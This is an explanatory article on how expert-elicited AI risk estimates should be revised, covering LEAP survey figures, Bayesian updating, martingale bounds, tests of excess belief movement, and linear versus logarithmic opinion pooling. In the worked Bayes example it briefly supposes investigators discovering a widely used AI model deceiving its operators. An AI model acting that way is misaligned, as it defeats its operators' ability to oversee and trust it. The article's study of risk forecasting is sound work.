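# How quantitative AI risk estimates built from expert judgment should be revised over time

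## Estimates of AI risk that rest on expert judgment, and the ways to revise them

A quantitative AI risk estimate puts a number on a possible effect of artificial intelligence, such as the probability that it causes a catastrophe by some year, or the year by which machines can do most human work. Many of the published numbers come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from people with relevant knowledge. Researchers ask many people the same question and combine the answers with an opinion pool, a formula that turns several people's probabilities into one (the simplest is an average). Evidence about AI keeps arriving after the estimate is made, and how the estimate should then change depends on both probability theory and how real panels of experts behave.

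A current example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, experts on the panel put the probability of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also from the institute, defines such a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, which is over 800 million people at today's population.

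Some researchers in the field give far higher numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) lists two more estimates: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave no time horizon, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's number is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes a stated condition holds, in this case that no regulation or coordinated slowdown intervenes.

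These estimates concern different outcomes, so they should not be compared directly. Extinction is a narrower event than the death of a tenth of humanity, so Hubinger and the LEAP experts disagree more than their percentages suggest. Sources can also report the same person's estimate differently. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute cites him for a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades.

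### Why the figures rest on judgment

Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity within five years, because none has happened. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on an earlier forecasting contest, notes that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history has killed that large a share of humanity that quickly.

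Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident that has never occurred by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method is hard to apply to AI. Developers train an advanced AI system on data rather than assembling it from components they designed, so they have no full blueprint from which to work out its behaviour. Outside researchers often lack access even to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A risk model can still break an AI disaster into steps, but experts have to estimate many of their probabilities.

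Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the chance of doom at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. This is a serious objection to the level of an estimate but a weaker objection to revising it, because a revision can have better grounds than the estimate it starts from. Two people who disagree tenfold about the chance of catastrophe may still agree that a certain test result is twice as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If they see that result, they can both use Bayes's rule to double their odds of catastrophe without first resolving their disagreement.

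### The arithmetic of one update

A probability, in this setting, is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The prior is the probability someone holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they hold after taking it into account. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, so that 5% is 0.05 divided by 0.95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence: how much more probable it is if the event will happen than if it will not. In these terms Bayes's rule is a single multiplication:

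posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and investigators then discover that a widely used AI model has been deceiving its operators. The expert judges that such a discovery had a 40% chance of turning up if AI is on course for catastrophe and a 10% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 40/10, or 4. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 19 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/(4 + 19), or about 17%.

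The same evidence moves different people by different numbers of percentage points:

| Prior | Prior odds | Odds after a likelihood ratio of 4 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3 to 997 | 12 to 997 | 1.2% |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 4 to 49 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Log odds, the logarithm of the odds, remove this unevenness. With natural logarithms, 5% has log odds of −2.94, a likelihood ratio of 4 adds 1.39, and the sum, −1.56, corresponds to 17% again. Everyone in the table moves by the same 1.39. Evidence against the event has a ratio below 1, so its logarithm is negative. The scale also shows how far apart two opinions are. A person at 2% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 5.4 to reach 10%. One news story is unlikely to provide evidence that strong, but a few years of AI research plausibly could.

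The 40% and the 10% in the example are still judgments. The rule makes them explicit, so a critic can argue that deceptive models were to be expected either way and that the ratio should have been closer to 1.

### Dates and events

LEAP's catastrophe figures give the probability that one event will happen by each of several deadlines. A timeline estimate is a probability distribution over the years in which something might first happen, usually with some probability left for "never" or "not this century".

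LEAP has also produced one of these for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its definition requires, among other things, that a system handle at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in primarily non-physical occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% probability that most panel members will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

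Treat those medians as the beliefs of one person and multiply them through, and the probability falls into five equal parts of 20%: arrival by 2039, from 2040 to 2050, from 2051 to 2065, later in the century, and not before 2100. (The headline year, 2050, is therefore not the year by which AGI is as likely as not. Only 40% of the probability lies before the end of it, and the halfway point comes in the late 2050s.)

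To update a distribution like this, a forecaster needs to say how probable the evidence is under each of the five parts, whereas a yes-or-no event needs only a single ratio. For example, a research result might be three times as probable if AGI arrives by 2039, and twice as probable if it arrives between 2040 and 2050, as it is under any of the other three parts. The weights are then 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 8, gives 37.5% for the first part, 25% for the second and 12.5% for each of the other three. The median moves to the middle of the 2040s, while the chance of no AGI before 2100 falls only from 20% to 12.5%, so a forecaster who reported only the median year would hide most of the result.

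The same news can affect estimates of when AGI will arrive and estimates of the probability of catastrophe quite differently. A large advance in model capabilities is direct evidence about the arrival date, but it affects the probability of catastrophe only through other beliefs about safeguards, governments, and how advanced systems will tend to behave. Two experts who agree on the date may disagree about those.

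Extinction forecasts also get less feedback than AGI timelines. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting accountable by tying predictions to objective measures and waiting for a deadline, but Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that "set a deadline and wait" is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened, and surviving to the deadline would reveal little about which forecast was better. For example, if one expert gives a catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.3% and another gives it 10%, they give its absence probabilities of 99.7% and 90%. Its absence would favour the first expert by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, so an observer who had trusted both equally would still have little reason to prefer either. AGI timelines may also take decades to resolve, but forecasters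 can test them against intermediate milestones in the meantime, and each year without AGI rules out one possible arrival date.

### Five routes to a revised group figure

Touzet and colleagues want models of AI risk to change continually with new evaluations, incidents and results from red teams, which are testers who try to make a system misbehave. Such evidence can enter an estimate pooled from many experts in five places, each of which calls for different inputs.

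- The organisers can update each expert and pool again. For this they need every expert's own prior, which publications often leave out, and a likelihood ratio from each expert, since two people can read one test result differently. They also need the formula that produced the original figure.
- Anyone can update the pooled figure itself. The published number serves as the prior, and the only other input is one likelihood ratio, which somebody has to choose on the group's behalf.
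- A decision maker can treat the opinions as data. She begins with a prior of her own and works out how probable these particular answers would be if a catastrophe were coming, and if it were not. That takes a model of the experts: how accurate they are, which way they lean, and how far they all draw on the same evidence.
- The researchers who ran the survey can ask the experts again. Nobody has to write down a likelihood ratio, because each expert takes in the news privately and reports a new number. The inputs are the experts' time, the same question and, as far as possible, the same people.
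- Finally, the group can apply a rule fixed in advance. Before the evidence exists, forecasters state what they would believe if a named event occurred, and if it does occur the figure moves accordingly. The rule needs events so clearly described that no one can argue afterwards about whether they happened.

*Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, offers candidates for such a rule. It draws on interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (generalist forecasters selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments). The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on AI risk.

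### Movements that evidence did not cause

A published estimate can change substantially even when nobody has learned anything new, and the definition of the event has perhaps the largest effect. In the survey that gave 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, the median expert gave 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the same year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both figures can be right because they refer to different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts in late 2025, used a threshold between these two, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18 of 24 risks, the experts put the probability of such an outcome by 2030 above 10% on a business-as-usual path. Combining that result with LEAP's 0.3% for the same year under the label "catastrophe"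 would give the false impression that the risk fell steeply between late 2025 and mid-2026.

Wording also affects timeline estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date AI researchers gave for "high-level machine intelligence", roughly the ability to do human work as well as people do, moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. When the surveyors asked about "full automation of labor" instead, which sounds like the same question, the median differed by more than 69 years, over five times the change between the surveys. The 13-year shift may still be real, since it compares answers to the same phrasing, but a small change in wording between surveys could outweigh a real change in opinion.

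The estimate also depends on the formula used to combine the experts' answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites estimates that 1,321 AI researchers gave in 2023 of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. An organisation that reported the median one year and the mean the next would triple its estimate. The switch would raise the odds as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, which is almost as strong as the imagined discovery of the deceptive model.

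A panel's estimate can also change because its members change. Take a panel of five who hold 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, with a median of 5%. If the person at 1% leaves and someone at 20% joins, the median doubles to 10% even though no one has changed their mind. In real surveys, several things tend to change at once. The audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk* gave a mean of 50.5% before the discussion began, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The paper offers several possible reasons: the audience had selected itself, the populations differed, the question now included the word "unimpeded", respondents chose from ranges where the researchers had typed in numbers, and AI had advanced for more than two years. Only the last is evidence about AI risk, and the data are not enough to determine how much of the gap it explains.

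Sometimes a revision changes only the description of a figure. After LEAP's first report appeared in 2025, a critic in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* objected that it presented one result as a probability when respondents had not given probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to judge, in 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matches the state of AI. The 23% is a forecast of a future vote, so a reader who had used it as a prior for rapid progress would have started from the wrong quantity.

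A change in an estimate counts as a revision only if someone can attribute it to evidence. Whoever publishes the new estimate should at least state what evidence has appeared since the last one and whether it suggests higher or lower risk, and should keep the same panel, question and pooling formula. If one of these has to change, the publisher can separate its effect with little extra work by applying the new formula to the old answers, giving a random half of the panel the old wording, or reporting separate results for the people who answered both times.

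## How one forecaster's estimate should move over time

Any revision of a group figure depends on how individuals change their minds, so the standard for a single forecaster comes first. Call her coherent if her probabilities obey the rules of probability and she revises them by Bayes's rule. A coherent forecaster can expect her estimate to change, but she cannot expect it to rise, or to fall, on average. If she did, she would already have grounds for a different number and should report that number today. With p(t) for her probability at time t:

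p(t) = expected value of p(t + 1), given what she knows at t

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and thinks there is a 30% chance that investigators will publish a finding within the year that would raise her estimate to 12%. Her estimate today must equal the average of her two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. If x is her estimate after a year with no such finding, then 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × x = 5, so she should lower her estimate to 2% in that case. If she thinks she would stay at 5%, her numbers are inconsistent, and her estimate today should be 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 5, or 7.1%.

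She can still predict which way her estimate will probably move next. In the example, it has a 70% chance of falling three points and a 30% chance of rising seven, so the average expected change is zero.

### How far a low estimate can climb

The same property limits how often a low estimate can become a high one. Suppose the forecaster at 5% stops revising the first time she reaches 50%. Her expected final estimate is still 5%, because the decision to stop uses only what she knows at the time. Let q be the chance that she ever reaches 50%. Those futures contribute at least 0.5 × q to the average and the others contribute at least zero, so 0.5 × q cannot exceed 0.05, and q is at most 10%. In general, the chance that an estimate of p ever reaches x is at most p/x, so she should put the chance that her estimate ever doubles at no more than 50%.

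Falls in her estimate are much less restricted. It can have up to a 96% chance of someday dropping from 5% to 1%, by the same reasoning applied to the probability that no catastrophe happens.

An observer who looks back after the danger has passed needs a different number. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, studied live win probabilities in sport and derived how often a team that ends up losing should have reached a given peak along the way. For an event that starts at probability p and does not happen, the chance that a coherent estimate at some point reached x is

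p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x

when the estimate moves continuously, and no more than that when it jumps. Starting from 5%, this gives 47% for a peak of at least 10% and 5.3% for a peak of at least 50%. So a forecaster who doubled her estimate of catastrophe and then saw nothing happen may have made no mistake at all.

### Carlsmith's argument about predictable worry

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the martingale property to AI in his essay "Predictable updating about AI risk". He had noticed that people, including himself, became much more worried each time a new model came out, even when they had expected models to improve.

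1. A coherent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold later.
2. She can foresee that AI systems will become far more capable.
3. She can also foresee that meeting such systems will frighten her more than reading about them does, because her gut responds to concrete things and hardly at all to abstract ones.
4. Her later judgement deserves her trust, since she will then have more to go on.
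5. So she should raise her estimate now, without waiting for the encounter.

Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, at that time a hypothetical model. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". She predicts that her probability of doom would be 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which averages to 18%. But when the model arrives and is scary smart, her probability rises to 50%. Had she foreseen that reaction and trusted it, she would have started at 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42%. Someone who starts at 18% should have at most a 36% chance of ever reaching 50%, but she had an 80% chance of doing so.

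His own estimates are an example. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and gave a 65% chance that the advanced, agentic systems that might cause one would be developed. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if such systems exist. He realised that he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when facing them, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

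The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. A woman with a phobia of flying can predict that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once she boards, but she should not raise it beforehand. Under the martingale property, a present estimate that differs from the expected future one is inconsistent with it, but either could be wrong. Carlsmith calls deciding between them a judgement call, and he trusts his future estimate more because he will have seen more by then.

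He also allows that some people with coherent estimates should expect to grow more worried. In an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill. If there is no waterfall, a sign at the one-mile mark will say so. The risk of death starts at 8%, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% when the sign fails to appear. Someone who thinks AGI is likely, thinks it is probably safe, and expects few early clues about its safety is in a similar position. But the rise is limited. With Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, learning that the advanced systems had arrived would raise his estimate from 5% to 7.7%. A jump to 50% would need further, surprising evidence.

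### When honest learning looks like drift

Published estimates often move in one direction for years. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that the forecasters were ignoring something. Between 1981 and 2019, professional forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills were too high on average, by 0.7 percentage points when forecasting four quarters ahead. Forecasters also tended to repeat their errors. Economists had usually read such patterns as irrationality or inattention.

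Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters who apply Bayes's rule without error but do not know how persistent changes in the interest rate are. They ran 500 artificial histories of 275 quarters each. Forecasters who began by underestimating persistence made errors much like those of real forecasters, and they still underestimated it considerably after almost 70 years of learning. Those whose initial beliefs were centred on the truth showed almost no such pattern of errors, while those who began by overestimating persistence erred in the opposite way. Learning was slow because quarterly ups and downs contain little information about the long run.

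This is a good defence against criticism made in hindsight. An AI forecaster who began with a reasonable but mistaken belief about the long-run pace of progress could move her forecast dates earlier year after year, as surveyed researchers did between 2022 and 2023, and still use the evidence properly each time. She could not have predicted those revisions herself, although anyone who started with a more accurate belief could have.

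This defence does not excuse a forecaster who predicts her own drift. Farmer and colleagues stress that their simulated agents expect, at every date, to make no systematic errors from then on, whereas Carlsmith is criticising someone who can already tell that the next model will change her mind. The defence also depends on slow feedback. Farmer and colleagues note that Bayesian learners find the truth soon enough when a quantity settles down quickly or repeats a regular pattern. A forecaster whose predictions of benchmark scores have been wrong in the same direction for five rounds in a row therefore has less of an excuse than one who has been slow to change her mind about 2070.

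### Comparing movement with certainty gained

If hindsight about the direction of an estimate's changes is unreliable, one can look instead at how much the estimate moves. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) define movement in a series of probabilities as the sum of the squared changes. They define uncertainty at probability p as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives.

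The proof is one line of algebra: for a single step from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1) × (p − p′). She knows the first factor before the step, and the second averages zero because her estimate is a martingale, so the product also averages zero. In the example that opened this section, the squared change is 0.0049 with probability 30% (from 5% to 12%) and 0.0009 with probability 70% (from 5% to 2%), for an average of 0.0021. Uncertainty starts at 0.0475 and averages 0.0454 afterwards, a fall of 0.0021.

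Too much movement means the forecaster keeps changing her mind without becoming surer. A forecaster at 5% who reliably drifts upward will show excess movement, because the formula picks up any predictable pull towards 50%. The test can therefore detect the habit Carlsmith describes.

The test needs many series of estimates to detect incoherent revision. Suppose a forecaster's yearly estimates are 5%, 10%, 8%, 20% and 15%. Her movement is 0.0198, while her uncertainty has risen by 0.08, so her movement exceeds her reduction in uncertainty. But this is weak evidence against her, because a coherent forecaster who starts at 5% has up to a 25% chance of reaching 20% at some point. The simplest version of the test would reject her at the usual 5% level only if her movement exceeded 0.95, nearly fifty times what it was. Repeated big swings are stronger evidence: by the bounds above, a path from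 5% to 25%, back to 5% and up to 25% again has at most about a 3% chance. Too little movement in a single series proves nothing, because some kinds of evidence lead a coherent forecaster to revise in tiny steps.

The test becomes informative with enough series. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 people gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Among frequent forecasters, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated strongly with excess movement in the second half (0.71). Random error in the reported probabilities also adds movement, but it would explain the whole excess only if its standard deviation were about 13 percentage points around a belief of 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed an excess of only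 about 5%.

AI forecasters get a great deal of weak evidence, and overreacting to it is one likely source of excess movement in their estimates. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in market data that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

Timelines need extra care because, as Augenblick and Rabin prove, any series of expected values could come from a coherent forecaster unless one also knows how uncertain the forecaster was. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its published AGI dates several times, but one cannot tell from the dates alone whether it moved too much. If a forecaster's expected date has a standard deviation of ten years, a single ten-year shift or four five-year shifts would equal all the movement she should expect.

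A forecaster's probability of AGI by a fixed year is a martingale, meaning that the average of her possible future estimates equals her current one. This makes it a better number to track than the median date, which most people publish and which is not a martingale. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2035 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2060. Her median is 2035. If she is about to learn the true date, her median has a 60% chance of staying at 2035 and a 40% chance of moving to 2060, so on average it will be 2045, even though she is updating correctly.

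### What quiet years do

The passage of time alone can change a forecaster's estimate. Suppose she gives a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next 24 years and thinks the hazard is constant, meaning that each year carries the same chance, about 0.44%, if no catastrophe has happened yet. After eight years without a catastrophe, 16 years remain, and the probability for the original deadline is 1 − 0.9^(16/24), or about 6.8%. Her estimate should therefore fall by about a third even if she learns nothing else. If she still says 10% for that deadline, she has in effect raised her estimate of the annual risk.

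Her estimate should fall less if she expects most of the danger to come late. If LEAP's catastrophe medians were one person's beliefs, getting through 2030 safely would remove the first 0.3% and rescale the rest, so the figure for 2050 would fall from 2% to 1.7% (1.7/99.7) and the figure for 2100 from 5% to 4.7%. A survey in 2031 that still found 2% for 2050 would therefore show a slight increase in concern.

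When the hazard is unknown, years without the event also make a low hazard more plausible. Laplace's rule of succession, which Epoch AI has explained in the context of AGI, treats every possible yearly chance as equally likely at the start. After N years without the event, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + 2). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) found severe problems with using the rule for AGI and built a more careful model, which gave about 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. If that 8% is spread over the sixteen years from 2021 at a constant hazard, six years without AGI reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to 5%. The forecaster should then revise the estimate again, because those six years also brought a great deal of evidence about how fast AI is improving.

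A rolling question, such as "within the next ten years", behaves differently from a fixed deadline. With the constant hazard above, the ten-year probability is 4.3% now and will be 4.3% after every quiet year. It can even rise. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, consider a letter that is in a desk with probability 80%, equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. Replace the drawers with decades and the letter with AGI, and the numbers are these:

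| Quiet decades so far | AGI by the end of the eighth decade | AGI within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The forecaster grows less confident that AGI will ever come but more inclined to expect it soon. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a question posted online in 2011, was about when a rolling ten-year estimate should start to fall. In this model, the estimate rises until the last decade and then falls to zero. A distribution that tails off gradually would produce a gentler peak.

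People find this hard. Of 61 students whom Falk and colleagues tested on the desk problem and a similar one about a late bus, 12 got both directions right, and none gave a correct set of numbers. In most answers, one of the probabilities stayed the same despite the failed search. Survey organisers who ask experts to update a rolling question should probably show them the fixed-deadline version beside it.

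To update a full timeline distribution when AGI has not arrived, the forecaster removes the probability assigned to past years and divides each remaining probability by their total. The distribution built earlier from LEAP's AGI medians has five parts, each with a 20% probability. If 2039 ends without AGI, the first part is removed and the other four rise to 25% each. The probability of AGI by 2050 falls from 40% to 25%, and the median moves from the late 2050s to the end of 2065. This procedure moves the median later as years pass without AGI, so a later median is not by itself a sign that the forecaster is making excuses.

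### From one forecaster to a panel

A panel's average has the martingale property only if the members and their weights stay the same and the experts agree on how probable each piece of news is, though they may disagree about what it means. Suppose two experts both give a piece of news a 30% chance of arriving. One is at 5% and would move to 12% if it arrives and 2% if it doesn't. The other is at 20% and would move to 34% or 14%. Their average is now 12.5% and will become 23% with the news or 8% without it, so its expected value is still 12.5%.

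If the second expert instead gives the news a 60% chance, and would move to 28% with it and 8% without it, she is still coherent. The panel's average would become 20% with the news or 5% without it. If the organiser also averages the experts' probabilities for the news, he gets 45%, which makes the expected future average 11.75%. This is below the current average of 12.5%, so the panel seems to expect its estimate to fall, although neither expert expects their own to.

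Private information can also make changes in the average forecast predictable. If one expert has seen an alarming result that her colleagues will read next month, anyone who knows this can predict that the average will rise. The Treasury bill forecasts show a similar pattern. Farmer and colleagues measured how strongly a revision predicts a further error in the same direction (zero would mean that revisions were the right size). Three quarters ahead, the figure was 0.62 for the average forecast and 0.29 for individual forecasts. The average therefore adjusted to news more slowly than individual forecasts did, although the researchers consider the difference fairly minor.

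The median of several experts' estimates can drift in a predictable direction even when they all agree on how likely bad news is. For example, three experts might put a risk at 4%, 5% and 6%, and agree that a test has a 50% chance of a bad result. The first would move to 8% after a bad result and to zero after a good one, and the other two would ignore the test. The median would be 6% after a bad result and 5% after a good one, so its expected value is 5.5%, half a percentage point above the current median.

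The bound on large rises is therefore weaker for a panel's median than for one forecaster. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had a median of 5%, and a single coherent forecaster who starts at 5% has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. For the panel's median to reach 50%, at least half the panel must be at 50% or more, so the average must be at least 25%. The average began at 16.2%, so even if it is a martingale, the median's chance of ever reaching 50% could be as high as 16.2/25, or about 65%, under this bound. To check whether experts are updating coherently, an organiser should therefore keep each person's answers and test those.

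## Linear and logarithmic pooling when new evidence arrives

When a new piece of evidence arrives, the organiser of an expert panel can update each expert's estimate and then pool the results, or pool the estimates first and then update the pooled figure. Whether the two orders give the same answer depends on the pooling method.

Let pᵢ(ω) be the probability that expert i gives to outcome ω, and let w₁ to wₙ be the experts' weights, which are never negative and sum to one. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

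p(ω) = w₁ × p₁(ω) + … + wₙ × pₙ(ω)

The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities together after raising each to the power of its expert's weight:

p(ω) = p₁(ω)^w₁ × … × pₙ(ω)^wₙ ÷ Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all outcomes, makes the probabilities sum to one. For a yes-or-no event, logarithmic pooling amounts to averaging the experts' log odds. With equal weights, forecasters usually call the result the geometric mean of odds.

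The linear pool is more common than the logarithmic pool. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2023) notes that it is widely used in meteorology, economics and medical diagnosis, and often outperforms more elaborate methods. Some AI forecasters prefer the logarithmic pool. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) asked 11 members to estimate the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming no catastrophe strikes before such systems exist. The answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest answers, took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, and published an estimate of 25%.

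### Does the order matter?

Suppose two equally weighted experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 30%. Evidence then arrives that both think had an 80% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the first expert's estimate rises from 1% to 3.9% and the second's from 30% to 63.2%.

| Pool | Before the evidence | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
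|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15.5% | 42.3% | 33.5% |
| Logarithmic | 6.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% |

The linear results differ by almost nine percentage points, and this one example proves that the order matters for a linear pool with fixed weights.

With a logarithmic pool, updating each expert's estimate before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled estimate, provided the experts agree on the likelihoods. Each expert multiplies pᵢ(ω) by the same number L(ω) and rescales. Pooling the results gives the old product times L(ω) raised to the power w₁ + … + wₙ, and the rescaling constants are absorbed into the normalising constant Z. Because the weights sum to one, the extra factor is L(ω), the same factor an organiser would apply to the pooled figure. If the weights summed to 2, pooling would count the evidence twice, which is a complication for anyone who extremises with weights that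 sum to more than one.

Statisticians call a pool externally Bayesian if it gives the same answer whether opinions are pooled before or after updating on new evidence. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, if the members of a group share a likelihood and certain regularity conditions hold, the logarithmic pool with non-negative weights summing to one is the only formula with this property. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986), which credits the term "externally Bayesian" to Albert Madansky, characterised every such formula and gave conditions under which the group's opinion is proportional to the geometric average of its members' opinions.

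These theorems depend on their conditions. A formula that took the logarithmic pool and then doubled the odds would still give the same answer whether the new evidence was applied before or after pooling, but it would turn a unanimous 5% into 9.5%. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) state Genest's result with a unanimity requirement, which excludes such formulas because the pool must return any opinion that all the experts share.

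### Repairing the linear pool

The linear pool gives consistent answers if the organiser treats it as a mixture. This means assuming that one of the experts is right and treating each expert's weight as the probability that it is that expert. New evidence should then change the weights as well as the experts' opinions.

In the example, the expert at 30% gave the evidence an overall probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. The expert at 1% gave it 20.6%. Bayes's rule multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the evidence and rescales:

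new wᵢ = wᵢ × Pᵢ(evidence) ÷ total over all experts

The equal weights become about 0.35 for the expert at 1% and 0.65 for the expert at 30%. Averaging the updated opinions with these weights restores the 42.3%. An organiser who keeps the old weights gives too little weight to the experts who had considered the evidence more likely. If the experts interpret the evidence the same way but started at different probabilities, the pooled estimate will therefore always move too little.

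This error can be large for timelines, and the passing of time is enough to cause it. All experts share the same likelihood, because a decade without AGI has probability zero if AGI arrives in that decade and probability one if it arrives later. Suppose two experts, Ann and Bob, divide their probability among four decades.

| AGI arrives in | Ann | Bob | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
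| 2030s | 70% | 1% | 35.5% | 22.8% |
| 2040s | 25% | 4% | 14.5% | 27.2% |
| 2050s | 4% | 25% | 14.5% | 27.2% |
| 2060s | 1% | 70% | 35.5% | 22.8% |

If the 2030s pass without AGI, updating the linear pool gives a 22.5% probability of AGI arriving in the 2040s. Updating Ann's and Bob's forecasts separately and then averaging them equally gives 43.7%. This figure is higher because Ann, who had put 70% on the 2030s, now puts 83% on the 2040s and still has half the weight. Her weight should have fallen to 23%, because she gave only a 30% probability to the 2030s passing without AGI, while Bob gave 99%.

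The logarithmic pool gives 35.3% for the 2040s whether the forecasts are pooled before or after updating on the evidence. However, before the evidence arrives, it makes the 2040s and 2050s the most likely decades, although neither expert favours them.

### Should the weights of a logarithmic pool change too?

External Bayesianity can look like a fault, because a logarithmic pool with fixed weights never gives more weight to the experts who anticipated events better. The expert at 30% gave the evidence nearly twice the probability that the expert at 1% did, yet their weights stay equal.

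If the organiser applies the new weights of 0.35 and 0.65 to the experts' updated log odds, the pooled probability is 31.5% instead of 20.8%. The pooled odds then rise sevenfold, although the evidence has a likelihood ratio of only 4. The two experts agree on how likely the evidence is with and without a catastrophe, and the expert at 30% expected the evidence more only because she thought catastrophe was more likely. The logarithmic pool has already raised the odds of catastrophe in response to the evidence, so changing the weights as well counts the same evidence twice.

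This reply does not cover evidence to which the experts gave different probabilities. Suppose one expert gave a benchmark result an 80% chance and the other gave it 20%, but both think it has no bearing on catastrophe. Pennock and Wellman point out that when everyone agrees that two events are independent, the logarithmic pool keeps them independent, but the linear pool in general does not. So the logarithmic pool stays at 6.2% when the result comes in. The linear pool, updated as a mixture, rises from 15.5% to 24.2% if the expert at 30% made the better forecast, and falls to 6.8% if the expert at 1% did. Both experts would call either change irrational, and it makes sense only if skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting catastrophes.

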